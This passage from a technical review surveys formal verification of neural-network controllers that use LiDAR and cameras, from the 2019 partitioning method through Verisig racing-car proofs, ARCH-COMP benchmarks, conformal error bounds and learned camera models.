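Sun and colleagues measured the parts of their method separately. They report no complete graph for any map and no computed safe set, and they did not time their method against another tool. Their last experiment compares their own solver with and without pre-processing, and they cite earlier work on SMC for the advantage over mixed-integer programming. Sun, in *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems* (2022), and Khedr, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), later included the work in their doctoral dissertations at the University of California, Irvine. Both dissertations reprint the same four tables without adding an end-to-end result.

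The published times do allow a rough estimate. Take the 82-neuron network with two layers, at 108 seconds of pre-processing per region and 2.6 seconds per test, and assume that the robot has no momentum, so that each region is one node. Testing every ordered pair of regions in sequence would take:

| Regions | Pairs | Pre-processing | Testing all pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 111 | 12,321 | 3 hours | 9 hours |
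| 2,418 | 5.8 million | 3 days | 6 months |
| 142,487 | 20 billion | 6 months | over 1,600 years |

The smallest map could be processed overnight, but the largest would take too long to be practical, even if this estimate is off by a factor of several. It could easily be off by that much, because it assumes that one region and one test are typical and that more beams would not slow the solver down.

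Grouping the destinations would greatly reduce the computing time, though the paper did not measure this effect. If about eight primary beams divided the largest map into 137 large regions, and the robot could reach four of them from any starting point, each starting region would need about 4,300 tests instead of 142,487. The total time would fall to about 50 years. Because the tests are independent, a thousand processors could finish them in under three weeks.

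Modeling momentum would require more tests. With 16 nodes per region, as in the earlier velocity example, there would be 256 times as many pairs, and testing them one at a time would take about three months even for the map with 111 regions. The number of network analyses grows with the square of the number of regions, because the algorithm tests pairs, although the paper describes this growth as exponential. The growth is exponential in the number of state variables, since each additional one multiplies the number of nodes.

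The pre-processing results also suggest a way to avoid testing pairs of regions. In the region Sun and colleagues used, the 82-neuron network had only 33 possible assignments. Each assignment applies to a convex piece of the region, and on that piece the robot's next state is an affine function of its current one. A program could therefore calculate the set of next states from each piece and look up which regions that set overlaps.

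Pre-processing would then take most of the time. For the 82-neuron network on the largest map, it would take about six months if run in sequence, or a few hours on a thousand processors. Deeper networks would still take a long time even on small maps. At three and a half hours per region, the three-layer network with 62 neurons would need 16 days for 111 regions.

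## What came after: LiDAR cars, cameras and current tools, 2019 to 2026

Sun and colleagues never ran their method from start to finish. Within months, Ivanov and colleagues attempted a complete closed-loop proof for a racing car that steers by LiDAR, and they presented the work at HSCC in 2020. They let their car turn, and cited the fixed scanner heading in the 2019 paper as an example of a constrained environment.

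### A car that can turn

The car is a tenth-scale model that drives through hallways with right-angled turns, at constant throttle and up to about 2.4 metres per second. A neural network converts the LiDAR distances into a steering angle ten times a second. Neither the car's motion nor its LiDAR readings are affine once the heading can change, so the method of Sun and colleagues does not apply. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system. They could not encode their LiDAR model in any other existing tool.

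A beam in this hallway can hit any of up to four walls, and each wall has its own distance formula. Verisig tracks a set of possible car states forward in time, whereas Sun and colleagues divided the map in advance. If a beam could hit one wall from some states in the set and a second wall from others, the calculation splits into two paths, and each needs its own proof. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

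The task was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to turn one corner. To keep the over-approximation small, Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into pieces half a centimetre wide, and into narrower ones where the proof failed.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and were trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks that used 21 beams. With 41 beams, it verified the smaller of two networks except for 2 of the 100 pieces, which had not finished after 24 hours. With 61 beams, still far short of the full 1,081, it verified neither network.

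The 298 beams in the 2019 experiments are not directly comparable with the 41 in the later car proof. The 298 were used in a test of dividing up the map, which involved no network and no moving robot. The 41 were used in a nearly complete proof about a network, a scanner and a car over 70 control steps. Each piece of that proof took more than three hours to compute, and running the pieces in sequence would take almost two weeks. However, a completed 2019 proof would have covered starting positions across a whole map, for all time.

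The network accounted for only about 10% of Verisig's running time, and the car's motion and the LiDAR model accounted for the rest. In the 2019 method, the network takes the most time. A much faster network verifier would therefore have sped up the 2019 method a great deal, but could have shortened the racing-car proofs by only about a tenth.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested the twelve 21-beam networks on the real car, for ten runs each in two versions of the hallway. They covered most of the reflective surfaces in one version and left the other unchanged.

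| Training algorithm | Units per layer | Networks verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

In total, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the shiny surfaces covered, compared with 76 of 120 with them uncovered. A shiny surface can deflect a beam and make the scanner register open space where there is a wall. The LiDAR model in the proof does not include this error.

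In the covered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, about 90% for both. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there, but these results support a weaker claim, that the model was fairly accurate in that hallway. In the uncovered hallway, the two verified DDPG networks were safe in only 2 of their 20 runs.

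The difficulty of the proof was more informative than its outcome. Both of those networks needed pieces 0.2 centimetres wide, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for every verified TD3 network with 21 beams. Ivanov and colleagues took the need for narrow pieces as a sign that a network overreacts to small changes in its input. They reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the corner, but could not train a network that coped with the missing beams.

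### Where Shoukry's group went

In *CAREER*, an undated poster for a research project on AI-controlled machines, Shoukry warns that even a formally verified system "may still fail in real scenarios" because the model in the proof differs from the real system. One aim of the project was to identify what caused such failures.

The group moved from LiDAR to cameras with NNLander-VeriF, a 2022 framework by Ulices Santa Cruz and Shoukry for aircraft that land by camera. Estornell, Jung and Everett explain in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) that the framework derives exact constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera poses. This applies the 2019 paper's strategy to cameras, which are harder to analyze than LiDAR. They add that keeping the constraints exact limits the framework to one kind of image change, a rotation combined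 with a shift.

Estornell and colleagues relax this by splitting the scene into objects, each with its own movement. They compute upper and lower bounds for every pixel and follow them through the controller and the equations of motion. The result is still a true over-approximation of where the system can go. But someone has to describe how each object moves in the image, and the demonstrations are simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

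In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) write that the imaging-adapted partitions of Sun and colleagues make LiDAR easier to model. They also describe a similar method for cameras by Habeeb and colleagues, whose "image-invariant regions" let a verifier treat many positions together.

In their own attempt, they trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road in a camera image. They tried to prove only that tiny changes to the image would not move the network's answer much, which did not involve a moving robot. Several verifiers rejected the network or returned errors, partly because they did not support its types of layer. One tool did return bounds, but they were too wide to be useful for steering. For pixel changes of at most 0.001 on a normalised scale, it placed the horizontal position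 of the road's centre between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide.

The 2019 method took the neural network as given, but Sun and Shoukry later worked on training networks to be provably correct. Their approach starts from a model of the machine and a formal specification. As Shoukry outlines it, reachability analysis first identifies families of piecewise affine functions that satisfy the specification. Ordinary training then produces a network, and a final step adjusts its weights so that it belongs to one of those families.

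*PeregriNN*, published by Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry in 2021, is a faster verifier for ReLU networks. Like the 2019 solver, it uses a convex optimiser to search through ReLU phases. Khedr describes several refinements, including a quick search for counterexamples by sampling. The optimiser can first approximate the ReLUs, with a penalty on the total error, and the search then fixes the phase of the ReLU with the largest error. *PeregriNN* checks input-output properties of a network, not closed loops. But testing one move between two regions amounts to such a check, so a faster verifier would be useful in the 2019 method.

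The group also tried to get rid of ReLU phases altogether. In Khedr's *DeepBern-Nets*, each unit applies a Bernstein polynomial,

$$\sigma(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} c_k \binom{n}{k} t^k (1-t)^{n-k}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $t$ is the unit's input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and training sets the coefficients $c_k$. The factors that multiply the coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and must lie between the smallest and the largest. If the coefficients are 0, 0.2 and 1, for example, the output stays between 0 and 1. A verifier can read off this bound without asking whether the unit is active.

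In a later poster with the same title as the first, Shoukry reports formal verification of networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. These networks are far larger than those of 2019, but the result again covers only networks. The designer also has to choose the special units before training, so the technique does not help with an existing ReLU controller. Training takes longer with these units.

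*RampoNN*, a 2025 paper by Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, uses reachability analysis to guide a search for security flaws with physical effects.

### What current tools can prove

Developers of closed-loop verification tools compare their tools each year on shared benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, and their input is at most 12 numbers describing the machine's state, not a LiDAR scan or an image.

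The navigation benchmark is the closest to the problem of 2019. A robot must drive around a square obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds, starting from anywhere in a square 0.2 units wide. Its network receives its position, heading and speed. There are two versions of the network, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust:

| Tool | Standard network | Robust network |
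|---|---:|---:|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s |

The immrax result is for a slightly different problem, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of five times a second. The change in training cut CORA's verification time by a factor of 180, which is a good argument for designing controllers to be easier to verify, as Shoukry's group has done.

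In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and, for 40 seconds, must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. No tool that reported a result could verify the benchmark as specified. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of starting velocities was halved. The approaching spacecraft's motion is linear, like that of the robot in the 2019 paper, and its neural network is small. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

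Unlike the 2019 method, these tools can handle nonlinear motion, and most of the benchmarks require safety at every instant, not only at each time step. In exchange, the proofs cover only small sets of starting states and at most 40 seconds of motion.

Some of the tools' speed comes from analysing the network with less computation. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output is at least 0 and at most $\tfrac34(z+1)$. A program chains such bounds through the layers to get two linear formulas that enclose the command for every state in a region, without choosing any ReLU phases. Because the formulas depend on the state, they also keep some of the link between state and command that Xiang and Johnson's boxes lost. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits the region and tries again.

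In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of these pieces at once. They argue that satisfiability solvers, mixed-integer programs and convex programs typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. This probably applies to SMC too, although they did not test it. Their verifier can also check barrier functions, which would restore a guarantee with no time limit if someone can find a suitable function.

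### Measuring the sensor's errors

Stray reflections are hard to capture in a formula. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead measure the perception system's error and put a statistical bound on it. Ivanov is a co-author, and the car has the same equations of motion as in the earlier study. This time, a neural network and a filter use 21 LiDAR beams to estimate how far the car is from a reference path. A simple rule then steers fully left or fully right.

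The bound comes from conformal prediction. Suppose 1,000 past errors are sorted from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the chance that it is no larger than the 951st past error is at least 95%. Errors along a single run depend on one another, so the bounds have to hold for the whole run. Geng and colleagues found that most of the error occurs near the corner, so they split the hallway into regions with separate bounds and divided the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. They based these regions on the measured errors, whereas the 2019 paper based its regions on the geometry of the LiDAR beams.

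With nine regions, Verisig showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The calculation took 212 hours. In 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time. Bounds that varied with time instead of place gave a distance of about 20 centimetres, roughly one centimetre less.

Unlike the 2019 method, this approach does not require anyone to specify how the scanner behaves. Noise and false readings count as error if they appear in the data. But the guarantee is now probabilistic and applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the data. A new hallway with shinier walls would require new measurements. Even in the original hallway, up to one run in twenty may fall outside the bounds, and the proof does not cover what happens in those runs.

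### Learning a model of the camera

Another option is to train a second neural network to imitate the camera. This network takes the machine's state and produces the picture the camera would take. A verifier can then analyse this network, the controller and the machine's motion together.

Earlier imitation cameras used extra random inputs to produce different images of the same position. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that these inputs harm verification because they have no physical meaning. The verifier must allow for a wide range of input values, and so must cover images that the real camera would never take. Their own model produces exactly one image per state. They train it to match the pixels that matter to the controller and to make the controller respond as it would to the real image. On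 four simulated tasks, the verifier's bounds on the margin of safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an earlier type of imitation camera.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. They keep the extra inputs but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting, with a known range. This seems the better choice for a machine that works outdoors, since bounds that are narrow because the model ignores the weather provide little information about the real camera.

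Their main test was a car that must brake before an obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, and the images are 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. Using an existing imitation of a greyscale camera, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier verifier had left 3,868 undecided. More than half of the safety proofs needed a step that works backwards from the unsafe states, as the 2019 algorithm does on its graph. The whole calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

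This complete result is for a greyscale model that produces rather poor imitations. It scored 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. Akinwande and colleagues built a colour model that scored 0.823 and used it to decide just over 80% of the cells.

They acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the imitation, and that no formal result links the imitation to the camera it replaces. The 2019 method has a similar gap between its ideal scanner and a real one, but its formula is exact for the ideal scanner. A learned camera model can differ even from the simulated camera it was trained to copy, and nobody has bounded that error.
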